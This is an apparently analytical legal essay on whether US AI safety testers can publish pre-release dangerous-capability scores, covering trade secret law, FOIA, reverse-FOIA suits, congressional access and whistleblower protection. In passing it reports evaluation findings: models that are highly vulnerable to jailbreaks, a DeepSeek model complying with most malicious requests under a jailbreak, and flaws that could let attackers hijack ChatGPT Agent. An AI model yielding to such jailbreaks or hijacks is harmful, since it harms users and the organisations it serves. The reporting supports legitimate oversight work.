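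The parties may also have meant an MOU to be less binding than a contract. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted the voluntary memoranda with a proposed California law that carried penalties for violations. If a developer could withdraw from its MOU without penalty, the MOU might not penalize the Center for breaking a promise of secrecy either, though the Trade Secrets Act would still apply to the Center's officials.

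Even an unenforceable promise can strengthen the developer's claim under Exemption 4, because the Supreme Court in *Argus Leader* looked for an "assurance of privacy" without discussing whether the supplier could enforce it. A written promise also helps show that the developer took reasonable steps to protect a trade secret. But even with a promise, a score that the government produced is not information "obtained from a person", as Exemption 4 requires.

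### How the British institute publishes

UK AISI also relies on voluntary access, and its record of publishing results in several forms shows that voluntary testing is compatible with regular publication. However, it said in a 2024 account of its approach that it would publish only selected parts of its evaluation results and would restrict proprietary, sensitive or national-security information.

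The UK AI Safety Institute published its first set of results in May 2024, covering five models from major developers under colour names such as Red and Purple. The anonymity mattered little when a finding applied to every model. All five were highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, so a customer of any of them learned something useful. It mattered more for the finding that two of the models could complete short tasks as agents, such as simple software engineering problems, because readers could not tell which two.

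The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which UK AISI first published in December 2025, combines results from many models. It reported that models completed about half of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks on average, up from around a tenth in early 2024. Such a figure helps a government or a hospital plan its defences without revealing how any one product performed. But the hospital can't use it to judge whether the system it is about to buy is more dangerous than average.

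Averages can also reveal more than their publisher intends. Suppose the Center published an average success rate of 12% on the 20-step attack across five models, and the developers of four of them had already announced rates of 0%, 0%, 10% and 10%. The five rates add up to 5 × 12 = 60 percentage points and the four known rates add up to 20, so the fifth model's rate is 40%. Anyone who knew which five models were averaged could link that secret rate to the fictional developer. The Center could avoid this by including more models, publishing a range, or waiting until the model is on sale.

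UK AISI has also published detailed results for named models. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. It cautioned that the simulated network lacked active defenders, so the result did not show that the model could defeat a well-protected organisation. Later in 2026 it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

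The Mythos result is very similar to the one the fictional officials want to publish, but the fictional model is still unannounced. Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview and given selected organisations access to it, so UK AISI did not reveal the model's existence. The British example therefore supports publishing a score once the developer has announced its model, even if the public cannot use it yet, but gives less support to publishing earlier.

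It isn't clear how far UK AISI needed the developers' permission to publish. Its arrangements with them are voluntary, so it has the same practical reason as the Center to avoid surprising them, and it would be unusual if Anthropic had not seen the text in advance. But at least some voluntary arrangements allow a tester to publish a named model's score with a plain warning about the score's limits, which weakens the argument that companies will provide models for testing only if the results stay secret.

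Publication in Britain can also weaken a claim to secrecy in the United States. If UK AISI published its score for a model, the Center could repeat that score without disclosing a secret. The Center's own score from a different task might still be confidential, because a rival could learn something new from it.

### When the developer publishes the government's findings

Developers also describe government tests in their own announcements and in system cards, the documents they issue with new models to report on safety tests and safeguards. This avoids most of the legal difficulty, since a developer can reveal its own secrets unless an agreement or the classification rules prevent it. Once it publishes a score, it can no longer claim that the score is confidential.

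OpenAI gave a detailed example in September 2025, when it reported that the Center had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have combined the flaws with other techniques to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day. Because it published the findings after the repair, the public learned what the government had found and attackers could not use the information.

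A company can publish a finding like that much more easily because the problem was fixed. In the fictional case, the developer cannot patch the model's ability to attack networks in the same way. It could strengthen the safeguards, but the model without them would still complete the attack. The developer might report the score anyway, leave it out, or write that the model "did not reliably complete" the attack, which would be true of 4 successes in 10.

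Readers usually cannot detect this selection. Suppose the Center tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons, and the system card reports reassuring results only for the last two. A reader cannot tell whether the Center never ran the cyberattack test or the developer left out its result. Comparing developers is also hard, because a company that publishes a bad score may look worse than one that hides a similar score.

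The Center may be unable to correct a developer's misleading account of a test. An official who replied that the model had in fact taken over the whole network four times would disclose the unpublished score, which the Trade Secrets Act or the agreement might prohibit. A developer that quotes one part of a test gives up secrecy for that part only.

An access agreement could limit this advantage by requiring any developer that mentions a government test to let the Center publish its own summary of that test, with the score for every area tested. Developers would not have to publish anything or mention the Center, but they could no longer quote only the results that suited them.

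## How can a company stop a publication or claim damages for one?

If the Center decides to publish its score of 4 out of 10 against the developer's wishes, the developer can ask a judge to block publication or claim damages afterwards. Blocking publication is usually more useful to the company, because a court can't undo the disclosure once competitors have seen the score. But the company has to learn of the planned publication in time, and federal rules require a warning only when somebody has requested the record.

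### Notice and objection

The warning system goes back to Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in June 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987). The order required agencies to adopt regulations for notifying a business when someone makes a FOIA request for records that contain its confidential commercial information. The Commerce Department's regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 4.9, has four steps (eCFR, *Confidential commercial information*).

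1. The department writes to the company, by certified mail or similar means, and either describes the information or encloses the records. It must do so if the company marked the information as confidential in good faith, or if officials have reason to believe that Exemption 4 may protect it.
2. The company has seven working days from receipt to object, or ten if it asks for an extension and gets one. It must identify what it wants withheld and explain why. If it does not reply, the department treats it as having no objection.
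3. Officials consider the objections and decide.
4. If they decide to release the information anyway, they send a second notice with their reasons. They may then release it seven working days after the company receives that notice, or ten if they grant an extension.

The second waiting period gives the company time to go to court. If the company uses all its time, the two periods together take at least 14 working days, and the fictional model goes on sale in ten. So if a journalist requested the score today, the developer could delay the score's release until after the launch just by objecting on the last permitted day.

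An agency need not give notice if it has already decided to withhold the information, if the information is lawfully public, or if a statute other than FOIA requires its disclosure. A regulation can also remove the duty if it meets the executive order's conditions, which include public comment and a narrow description of the records covered. A Commerce rule requiring release of AI test results could therefore spare the Center from notifying each developer.

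This procedure may not cover a score that the government produced itself. The regulation covers information "obtained by the Department from a submitter", so officials who regard the score as their own work could conclude that they owe the developer no notice. They would risk a judge disagreeing and finding that the developer never had a chance to object.

### The National Cyber Director's proposal

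The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that has been handling requests about the secret testing framework, proposed its first FOIA regulations in the Federal Register (2026) on 31 March, with comments due by 15 May. Under the proposal, a company would get notice and a "reasonable time" to object, which the office would set in each notice. The office would also wait a "reasonable" time, with no set number of days, between deciding to release information and releasing it.

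A developer might get less time than Commerce allows, or a requester might wait longer. The proposal also classes requests that need a company's review as complex, which puts them in the slowest of three processing tracks. Like Commerce's regulation, it ties notice to a FOIA request or appeal. Its definition of confidential commercial information covers "records provided to the government by a submitter", which would not naturally include a score that the Center produced and shared with the White House.

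### When nobody has requested the record

Neither the executive order nor Commerce's regulation requires an agency to notify the developer when it publishes test results on its own initiative. The order applies to records "when those records are requested" under FOIA, and the regulation requires notice "of a FOIA request or administrative appeal". A company also could not sue to enforce the order, because its last section disclaims any enforceable right.

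The developer would have to rely on a notice clause in its access agreement. Without one, it might learn of the publication from the Center's website.

But a company that finds out can still sue. The Justice Department's guide to reverse-FOIA suits lists several that challenged disclosures not made in response to a FOIA request. In one, the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, challenged an election agency's plan to put an investigation file in its public records room. The Center would also have a practical reason to give notice voluntarily. If its decision went to court, the company's written objection and the Center's reasoned reply would be the best evidence that officials had considered the company's interests.

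### The reverse-FOIA suit

A developer that sues would argue under the Administrative Procedure Act that publication would violate the Trade Secrets Act, a route the Supreme Court left open in *Chrysler*. It has to wait for a final decision to disclose. In 2004 the Fifth Circuit reversed an injunction against releasing information that an agency had decided to withhold, so a rumour that the Center is considering publication would not be enough.

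In a reverse-FOIA suit, the company has to show why the agency may not release a record, whereas when a requester sues, the agency must justify withholding it. The exception is when the agency says it can release information because it is already public. The D.C. Circuit expects whoever makes that claim to prove it for each document.

Judges normally look only at the administrative record, which is the material the agency had when it decided. In a 1998 case about a mapping agency, the judge refused to read sworn statements that the company had not given to the agency. The developer's seven days to object are therefore its main chance to present evidence. If its objection says only that the score is commercially sensitive, it may be unable to add later that a rival could use the score to redirect its own computing power. A judge will consider the facts afresh only if the agency's procedure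 was seriously inadequate.

The judge also defers to the agency's assessment of the facts. In *CNA*, the D.C. Circuit accepted the Labor Department's prediction of what disclosure would lead to because it was no less plausible than the insurers' conflicting prediction. That deference has mattered less since *Argus Leader*, because a company no longer has to prove competitive harm. The main dispute in the fictional case is whether the government "obtained" its own score from the developer, which is largely a legal question. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what statutes mean, so the Center could not expect much deference on that question.

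Agencies sometimes lose these cases, often through carelessness. In 1992 a Washington judge permanently barred NASA from releasing information about McDonnell Douglas because the agency had called the company's evidence unconvincing without producing anything to rebut it. In 1995 another ruling in the company's favour denied NASA a chance to repair its reasoning. Other judges have sent the decision back to the agency for a better explanation, and that delay would help a developer whose model is two weeks from launch nearly as much as winning.

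A company headquartered in California can generally bring the suit there, and would have good reason to, because the Ninth Circuit's raisin decision is the precedent most favourable to its claim that a government measurement is company information.

### Temporary orders

A full reverse-FOIA suit can take months or years, so the developer would first ask for a temporary order. The quickest is a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within hours. It ordinarily lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once by the same length for good cause. A preliminary injunction follows a hearing at which both sides argue, and it can last until the case ends.

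A judge deciding on an injunction asks whether the developer is likely to win and whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair, then weighs the effect on the government and the public interest. The question of harm favours the developer, because publication ends secrecy permanently. If the Center argued that the developer could claim damages later, the developer would reply that such claims against the government are uncertain.

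Officials can argue that publication serves the public interest, an argument that *Seife* denied to requesters under FOIA. A judge deciding whether to block publication temporarily can consider that it would give hospitals and power companies two weeks to prepare for a new kind of attack. The developer would answer that the public has no interest in an unlawful disclosure, and that a general warning would be enough.

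### Two weeks in December

Suppose the testers finish on 1 December 2026 and the model goes on sale on 15 December. Nobody has requested the score, so the Center may choose how much warning to give, and it gives a few days.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tue 1 December | The testers count four successes in ten runs, and the Center's director decides in principle to publish |
| Wed 2 December | The Center tells the developer and asks for objections by Monday |
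| Mon 7 December | The developer objects, with a statement from an executive on how rivals could use the score |
| Tue 8 December | The Center rejects the objection in writing and says it will publish on Thursday |
| Wed 9 December | The developer sues in California and asks for a temporary restraining order |
| Thu 10 December | The judge blocks publication for 14 days |
| Tue 15 December | The model goes on sale |
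| Thu 24 December | The order expires, unless the judge extends it to 7 January 2027 or grants a preliminary injunction |

Although the Center acted quickly at every step, the public heard nothing before the launch. The developer could delay publication by two weeks without winning its case, as long as it persuaded one judge that the question was serious enough to justify the delay. A judge with a day to read about an unsettled area of law might well agree. If the judge had refused, the Center could have published on 10 December, five days before the launch.

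If a journalist had requested the score on 1 December, the dates would be later even without a lawsuit. A developer notified on 2 December that used all seven of its working days would object on 11 December. If it received the Center's rejection on 14 December, the Center could release the score on 23 December at the earliest. With both extensions and an equally prompt reply from the Center, the earliest release date would be 4 January 2027.

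The Center could save time by issuing only a general warning on 1 December and litigating only over the name and the score. If it announced its publication plans before testing began, most of the argument would take place before publication became urgent. After 15 December, it could ask the judge to lift the order, because the model's existence would no longer be secret.

### Money for breaking a promise

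Once the score is public, a suit to prevent its release is usually pointless, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not provide damages. To claim damages, the company needs another law under which the government has agreed to pay them.

A company usually sues over a broken agreement under the Tucker Act, 28 U.S.C. § 1491, which lets companies bring contract claims against the United States in the Court of Federal Claims. The closest precedent involves a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) between the Air Force and Spectrum Sciences and Software, which had developed a conveyor for assembling munitions. The law firm Venable's *Air Force Found Liable for Breach of a Cooperative Research and Development* (2009) reports that the court found the Air Force liable for disclosing proprietary information that the agreement protected.

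According to Seyfarth's *Court of Federal Claims Details How to Compute Damages for Misappropriation*, the court then valued the lost secret by asking what a willing buyer would have paid for it, rejecting the government's view that this was a claim for lost profits. It multiplied the number of conveyors the Air Force expected to buy by the company's bid price and a reasonable profit rate, then subtracted a discount for risk. With invented figures, 200 conveyors at $10,000 each and a 10% profit would give $200,000, and a 25% risk discount would reduce that to $150,000.

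That method works poorly for a test score, because a rival can build a conveyor from the right drawings but cannot build a model from knowing that it succeeded in 4 of 10 runs. The developer would have to prove what a competitor would have paid to know that figure two weeks early. Full transcripts would be worth more than the score. The developer would also need to show that its agreement was a binding contract and that the secrecy promise covered test results. If the MOU was only a statement of intent, the claim would fail.

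### The thyroid drug on the FDA's website

For wrongs that do not depend on a contract, a company can also sue the United States, instead of the official, under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the government liable for many wrongful acts by its employees. The company must first file a claim with the agency within two years, and can go to court once the agency refuses the claim or has had six months to answer.

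The leading example is the D.C. Circuit's *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2005). Jerome Stevens made Unithroid, a pill for thyroid disease. Its FDA application described how it processed the active ingredient and the order in which it combined the ingredients. The agency approved the drug on 21 August 2000 and posted the company's manufacturing secrets online the next day. The company did not notice until 18 December. After repeated requests, the FDA removed the last of the material on 23 January 2001.

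The company claimed more than $1.3 billion. The trial judge dismissed the claims, partly because he thought the real injury came from a different FDA decision, which extended a deadline and let competitors keep selling unapproved versions of the drug. That extension was a "discretionary function", a choice that officials make on policy grounds, and the Tort Claims Act doesn't allow suits over such choices.

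Judge Rogers, writing for the appeals court, reinstated the claims for misuse of trade secrets and breach of confidence. The company had alleged that the disclosure caused a separate injury, and both sides appeared to accept that officials had no discretion to reveal secrets that federal law protected. She also held that the Act's list of excluded wrongs, such as interference with contract rights, did not cover these claims. But the case was still at the stage where a judge assumes the company's allegations are true. The FDA said that none of the competitors had used the posted information. The company's estimate of its losses assumed that it and one other manufacturer would have shared 90% of the market. The trial judge thought that was possible only if the FDA had kept to its deadline.

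Unlike the FDA, which posted a manufacturer's own account of its process, apparently by accident according to the agency, the Center would deliberately publish a score that its staff had produced. If the Trade Secrets Act covers the score, officials cannot lawfully choose to publish it, and *Jerome Stevens* helps the developer. If the Act does not cover it, warning the public about a danger is a policy decision of the sort that the discretionary-function exception protects. A damages claim would therefore depend on whether the Act covers the score, the same unsettled question as in a suit to stop publication.

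The Tort Claims Act also excludes claims for libel, slander and misrepresentation. A developer whose customers left because the Center called its model dangerous could not recover damages by arguing that the Center was wrong or unfair.

### Which court, and which law

A company can lose years by choosing the wrong court. In *U.S. Marine, Inc. v. United States* (Justia, 2013), the Navy had given contractors detailed design drawings of a special-operations boat without the builder's consent, despite a notice on the drawings limiting their use. U.S. Marine sued for misuse of trade secrets and won damages at trial. The Fifth Circuit set the award aside because the claim belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, and the Federal Circuit agreed. U.S. Marine had no contract with the Navy, and the Federal Bar Association (2012) reported that a dissenting Fifth Circuit judge feared the company would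 have no remedy. In another case from that period, government lawyers argued the opposite, that trade-secret claims outside a contract belong under tort law.

An AI developer would usually have signed its own access agreement, so it is less likely to find that neither court will hear its claim. But a judge may treat any complaint about disclosure as a contract claim and send it to a court that ordinarily awards only money. According to IP Update, the Ninth Circuit similarly held in *United Aeronautical* (2023) that federal contractors must bring most trade-secret claims against agencies outside the district courts. That ruling concerned a statute on procurement disputes, and the access agreements do not appear to be procurement contracts. A developer seeking an injunction would still do better to rely on the Trade Secrets Act than on the wording of its agreement.

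The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets companies sue each other in federal court over stolen secrets, is little use against the Center. Section 1833(a) of the federal criminal code exempts "any otherwise lawful activity conducted by a governmental entity of the United States". A developer could argue that a publication that violated § 1905 was not lawful. It would still need a provision in the statute allowing such suits against the federal government, and the Act has no express waiver of immunity.

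Finally, the developer could claim that the disclosure was a taking of its property, an argument the Supreme Court accepted for some pesticide data in *Monsanto*. Whether this argument covers leaks by regulators was unsettled in January 2024. *US FDA's trade secret disclosure still a live legal question* (Serebrov, 2024) reported that the Court of Federal Claims had dismissed some of the drug maker Vanda's claims over disclosures by FDA reviewers but had not decided its takings claim.

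### Withdrawing access

A developer that dislikes a publication can also refuse to lend its next model. It does not have to go to court, or show that the score was secret or that the Center broke a promise. Its reason can be a loss of reputation, which neither Exemption 4 nor the Tort Claims Act protects against.

The Center would only be able to buy access after the launch and test the public version, as any customer can. A developer could also cooperate less without leaving. It could deliver the model three days before launch instead of three weeks, keep the safeguards on, or leave out the documentation, and outsiders would probably never know.

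Withdrawing would also hurt the developer, which would lose testers who can draw on classified knowledge of cyberattacks and weapons and would have to explain its departure to Congress while some members want to make testing compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated their agreements instead of ending them after the late-2024 reports that named their models. But both companies may well have approved those reports, so their response does not show how a developer would react to a report it had opposed.

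The threat that developers will stop cooperating probably influences publication more than lawsuits do, because officials must consider it whenever they decide whether to publish, even when the law allows publication. *Bloomberg* indicates that they cannot refuse a FOIA request under Exemption 4 merely to keep developers cooperative. But if nobody has requested the results, officials can leave them unpublished for that reason alone, without explaining why.

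## Who may see the results if the public may not?

Officials who cannot publish the score of 4 out of 10 may still want to show it to a congressional committee, another federal agency, a state regulator or an allied government, any of which could use it. A tester who believes that her superiors are hiding a danger may also want to report them. Section 1905 does not distinguish between these audiences and the public, but other laws do, and most of those favour Congress.

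### Congress

An agency cannot use FOIA's exemptions against Congress, because the statute "is not authority to withhold information from Congress" (5 U.S.C. § 552(d)). The law firm Covington (2022) warns companies that an agency may not rely on the trade secret exemption, Exemption 4, to withhold their information from congressional investigators. The Center could therefore cite Exemption 4 to a journalist who asked for the ten transcripts, but not to a committee chair.

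The Justice Department has treated a request from a committee or its chair as a request from Congress, but a request from an individual member as an ordinary FOIA request. The D.C. Circuit took a broader view of members' access in *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979). It also held that the Army could still withhold a memorandum from the public after giving it to a congressman, so the Center would not lose Exemption 4 protection by briefing Congress.

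Section 1905 is a harder question because it has no express exception for Congress, as some secrecy statutes do. Covington quotes one that protects material companies submit for an agency's review of proposed transactions but allows disclosure "to either House of the Congress" and its committees. A developer could argue that Congress would have put a similar exception in § 1905 if it had wanted one.

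Courts have given companies little help in keeping their secrets from Congress. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), an oil company tried to stop the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from giving a House subcommittee its data on natural gas reserves. The D.C. Circuit allowed the transfer, and in later FTC cases it presumed that committees would handle companies' secrets responsibly. Those decisions rested mainly on the FTC's own statute, which forbade making trade secrets public, and the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) is worded more broadly. Still, because a committee's power to investigate comes from the Constitution, a judge would probably accept a request within the committee's jurisdiction as legal authority for the disclosure. Officials would be safer disclosing test results under a subpoena than volunteering them.

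The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has its own right of access to agency records. Under 31 U.S.C. § 716, it must protect a record's confidentiality to the same degree as the agency that supplied it, and its staff face the same penalties as the agency's staff for unauthorised disclosure. The section does not let the GAO withhold information from Congress.

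A committee can also make the score public more safely than any other recipient could. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they do in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed the rest in the record. The next year, the Supreme Court held that the clause protected him and his aides for what happened at that meeting, but not for arranging private publication afterwards. By the same reasoning, a committee chair could read the fictional score aloud at a hearing.

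The committee can ask for the score only if it knows the score exists. If the administration refuses, the committee's majority must be willing to issue a subpoena and enforce it in court, which would take far longer than the two weeks before the fictional model's release.

### Other federal agencies

In November 2024 the Center set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which brought together specialists from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. Members need to see test results to do their work. Read literally, § 1905 makes no exception for sharing results with officials in other departments, but a developer that agrees to joint testing also agrees that the testers may see the results. If an agreement named only the Center, officials would need some other authority to share the results with other departments.

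When one agency shares confidential information with another, the duty of secrecy generally extends to the recipients. Under 44 U.S.C. § 3510, part of the statute on federal paperwork, the laws against unlawful disclosure apply to the receiving agency's staff just as they applied to the staff who first obtained the information. Section 1905 leads to the same result for federal employees, because a cybersecurity analyst learns a score in the course of her official duties whether she ran the test or received an email about it.

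Confidentiality is weaker at most of the Energy Department's national laboratories because contractors run them, and § 1905 does not cover the contractors' scientists. Those scientists' duty of secrecy depends on the contract and on any undertakings the Center obtains before it shares a transcript. The Center also has to pass on any limits in its agreement with the developer, such as a promise to use the material only for testing, because the receiving agency did not sign that agreement.

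Sharing within the government lets agencies defend their own networks and intelligence staff compare the model's tactics with those of foreign hackers. But a cybersecurity agency that warned hospitals about a particular model would be disclosing information outside the government, so § 1905 would apply to it as it does to the Center.

### State regulators

A state regulator investigating the fictional developer would be in a weaker position than a congressional committee. Section 552(d) does not mention states, § 1905 has no exception for them, and the paperwork statute's rule covers only federal agencies. A state official who received the score would not be bound by the secrecy that § 1905 imposes on federal staff. State public records laws also differ, so a journalist who could not get the score from a federal agency might request it from the state.

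A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation, 21 C.F.R. § 20.88, lets the FDA share confidential commercial information with state officials for cooperative regulatory work if the state agency shows that it has the legal power to protect the information and promises not to release it. The FDA must also find a ground for sharing, such as the company's written consent or the interest of public health. The Commerce Department could propose a similar rule for the Center, but it would again need authority from Congress to override § 1905. Until then, a state's simplest options are to get the developer's consent or to use its own law to demand test results from the developer.

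### The White House request about UK AISI

Sharing results with a foreign government raises the same problem under § 1905, and the developer can again solve it by consenting. The developer can also lend its model directly to the foreign institute. The White House intervened in this kind of direct lending in September 2026.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after a U.S. review, citing a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter (Reuters via CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's summary of the story. The administration official said the government wanted to secure U.S. systems before companies shared the models with American partners. A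 British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

Accounts differ on how new the policy was. The American official told Politico that the policy had applied to "every new frontier model that comes out", whereas Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy. Anthropic had not given UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, and said only a set of U.S. organisations could use it. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

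Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, had acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September. He wrote that the institute still had pre-release access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. After the Politico story, the British government said that UK AISI continued to work closely with the U.S. government and both companies.

None of these accounts mentions a trade secret, a confidentiality clause or any legal power behind the request. The official cited security. But the request could still affect publication considerably, because UK AISI has published detailed results for named American models while the Center has gone quiet. If British testers receive a model only after the Center has finished with it, any British report will also come later, perhaps after the launch. If they never receive it, they can test only what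 a customer can buy.

### Telling the press

The main whistleblower statute for federal employees, 5 U.S.C. § 2302(b)(8), forbids agencies from punishing employees for disclosing information they reasonably believe shows "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A tester who told a reporter about the 20-step attack would want to rely on that clause. The statute does not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", or disclosures of information that an executive order requires officials to keep secret in the interest of national defence or foreign affairs.

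The Supreme Court considered the meaning of "law" in that exception in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). In July 2003, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its air marshals about a plot to hijack passenger flights. A few days later, it cancelled all overnight missions from Las Vegas. Robert MacLean, a marshal there, asked why, and a supervisor told him that the agency was saving money on hotels. The inspector general's office told him that nothing could be done. He then told a reporter about the cancellations, members of Congress protested, and the TSA restored the missions within 24 hours of the story. The TSA fired him in April 2006, after he admitted being the source.

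TSA regulations plainly prohibited what MacLean had done, but Chief Justice Roberts, writing for seven justices, held that a regulation was not a "law" for this purpose. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in the same section, including once in the sentence at issue, so its choice of "law" alone looked deliberate. If regulations counted as "law," an agency could defeat the statute by adopting a rule against whistleblowing. The government relied on *Chrysler*, where the Court held that "law" ordinarily includes regulations with the force of law, but Roberts found the statute's wording clear enough to overcome that presumption.

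The government also argued that Congress had ordered the TSA to write those regulations. Roberts answered that the statute left the agency to decide which disclosures would be "detrimental to the security of transportation", so the prohibition came from the agency's decision. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Kennedy, agreed that regulations did not count but thought that Congress itself had prohibited the disclosure. She pointed out that adding a clause to the statute stating that such disclosures "are prohibited" would probably have changed the result.

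The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2014) warned that an employee might know nothing about the threats, costs and alternatives the agency had weighed. That objection also applies to a tester, who might not know that the developer had already strengthened its safeguards. Roberts called the government's concerns legitimate but left it to Congress and the president to address them.

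Section 1905 differs from the TSA's statute because it forbids disclosure directly. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, held in *Kent v. General Services Administration* (1993) that § 1905 was a specific prohibition. The Federal Circuit, which reviews the Board's decisions, agreed when it ruled for MacLean in *MacLean v. Department of Homeland Security* (2013). It placed § 1905 "squarely" within the exception and contrasted the section's detailed list with the TSA's vague standard. That was an aside, because MacLean's case did not involve § 1905, and the Supreme Court did not take up the point. It is still strong evidence of how a tribunal would treat a tester who leaked a developer's secret.

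The outcome for the tester therefore depends on what made the score secret.

| What forbids telling the press | Effect on whistleblower protection |
|---|---|
| § 1905, if it covers the score | Removes it, under *Kent* and the Federal Circuit's reasoning |
| The ban in the CRADA statute on disclosing a partner's secrets | Probably removes it, because the statute itself forbids disclosure |
| A laboratory director's decision to protect a result under the CRADA statute | Probably leaves it in place, because the ban comes from the director's choice |
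| A Commerce Department regulation | Leaves it in place, under *MacLean* |
| The access agreement or a Center policy | Leaves it in place |
| An executive order requiring secrecy for national defence | Removes it |

A regulation cannot remove whistleblower protection, but under *Chrysler* a valid one can authorise a disclosure that § 1905 would otherwise forbid. If Commerce adopted a rule allowing the Center to publish findings of dangerous capabilities, a tester who revealed such a finding could argue that § 1905 no longer prohibited her disclosure.

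The tester would also have to show that she reasonably believed in a substantial and specific danger. Ten runs on a simulated network, with a version that customers would never receive, might not persuade a judge. The statute restricts only personnel actions, such as dismissal, so it would not stop a prosecutor who thought § 1905 covered the score. MacLean waited almost nine years after his dismissal for the Supreme Court's ruling, which established only that the law had not specifically prohibited his disclosure.

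Congress has excluded some agencies from the statute, including the National Security Agency. An analyst there who disagreed with a decision about a "covered frontier model" would have to use the separate, narrower procedures for intelligence staff.

### Reporting in confidence

Employees are much better protected when they report to an official investigator. The whistleblower statute separately protects reports to an agency's inspector general or to the Special Counsel, an independent office that investigates reprisals, and the exception for disclosures "prohibited by law" does not apply to those reports. A Federal Circuit ruling on an employee named Freeman, available on FindLaw, confirms that employees remain protected even when they disclose information that an executive order keeps secret, if they disclose it only to designated recipients such as these.

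A nondisclosure agreement cannot take those rights away. According to the MSPB's *Prohibited Personnel Practice 13*, agencies' secrecy forms and policies for employees must include a notice of their rights, including the right to communicate with Congress. Congress had been attaching a similar condition to agency spending since 1988. So if the Center asks its testers to sign a secrecy form before they handle an unreleased model, the form must include that notice.

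According to an inspector general's report posted by House Oversight Democrats, the FDA monitored the computers of five scientists in its medical devices centre between April 2010 and October 2011, suspecting them of sending trade secrets or confidential commercial information outside the agency. The software took rapid screenshots and captured the scientists' legally protected emails to members of Congress. The monitoring continued even though, according to an advocacy group's release carried by Common Dreams (2012), the inspector general had refused the FDA's request to act against the whistleblowers and had told the agency that their communications with Congress were protected.

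The Associated Press (2014) reported that the inspector general nevertheless called the surveillance "reasonable" in 2014 because the employees were leaking confidential information to the press. A witness quoted by the watchdog group POGO disputed that anyone had confirmed such a leak. Darrell Issa, the Republican who chaired the House committee, argued that the public had a right to know whether a product was safe even if it was not yet on the market. A tester at the Center who emailed a congressional office about an unreleased model would have the same rights as the scientists and the same reason to wonder whether her employer was monitoring her email.

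The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects people from liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). The immunity also covers trade secrets disclosed in documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. It is most useful to the developer's employees, who could tell a regulator, for example, that the company had lied to the Center about a test.

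The immunity does not cover a conversation with a reporter, because that is not a confidential report. It also requires a suspected violation of law, and no general federal law forbids a company to build a model that can attack networks. An engineer who reported only that a model was dangerous might therefore not be protected, although a federal tester with the same concern could still go to the inspector general.

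### What confidential channels leave out

If every channel worked quickly in the fictional case, a committee, several federal agencies and the inspector general could have the score before 15 December. Federal network defenders could prepare for the attack, and the committee could ask the developer to delay its launch. Sharing the score this way may protect the government's own systems nearly as well as publishing it, and would reveal much less to competitors.

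Neither the hospital about to buy the model nor the small companies whose networks an attacker might try first would learn anything. Outside researchers could not check whether the Center's simulated network was realistic or whether the testers had given the model too much help. Secrecy also makes it harder to judge the officials. MacLean had already complained to his supervisor and the inspector general's office, but the TSA changed its decision only after the press reported the story.

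## What have US testers published, and why did they stop in 2026?

The Center has not published most of its findings about AI models, and it appears to have published nothing since June 2026. Trade secret and confidentiality law helps explain why it published so little before then, but cannot explain the halt, because neither the Trade Secrets Act nor Exemption 4 changed that summer. The changes that summer were an executive order and, according to press reports, an instruction from the White House.

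### Five reports from more than 40 evaluations

The Center and UK AISI published two joint reports in late 2024 on models they had tested before release, but published them only after the models were out. The report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 19 November, four weeks after the model launched. The report on OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December, 13 days after the full version went on sale. The reports were detailed. For example, the Center wrote that o1 solved 45% of 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. But neither report disclosed an unannounced product, so neither is a precedent for publishing a score two weeks before a launch.

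The Center's later reports were about Chinese models with open weights. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the office of Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cites evaluations of DeepSeek models dated 30 September 2025 and 1 May 2026. Between the two, the Center also reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the September report, the most secure DeepSeek model tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

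By May 2026 NIST said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. If each of the five reports counts as one, the Center had published about one evaluation in eight. That share is rough because a report can cover several models, and OpenAI itself published some of the Center's findings on ChatGPT Agent.

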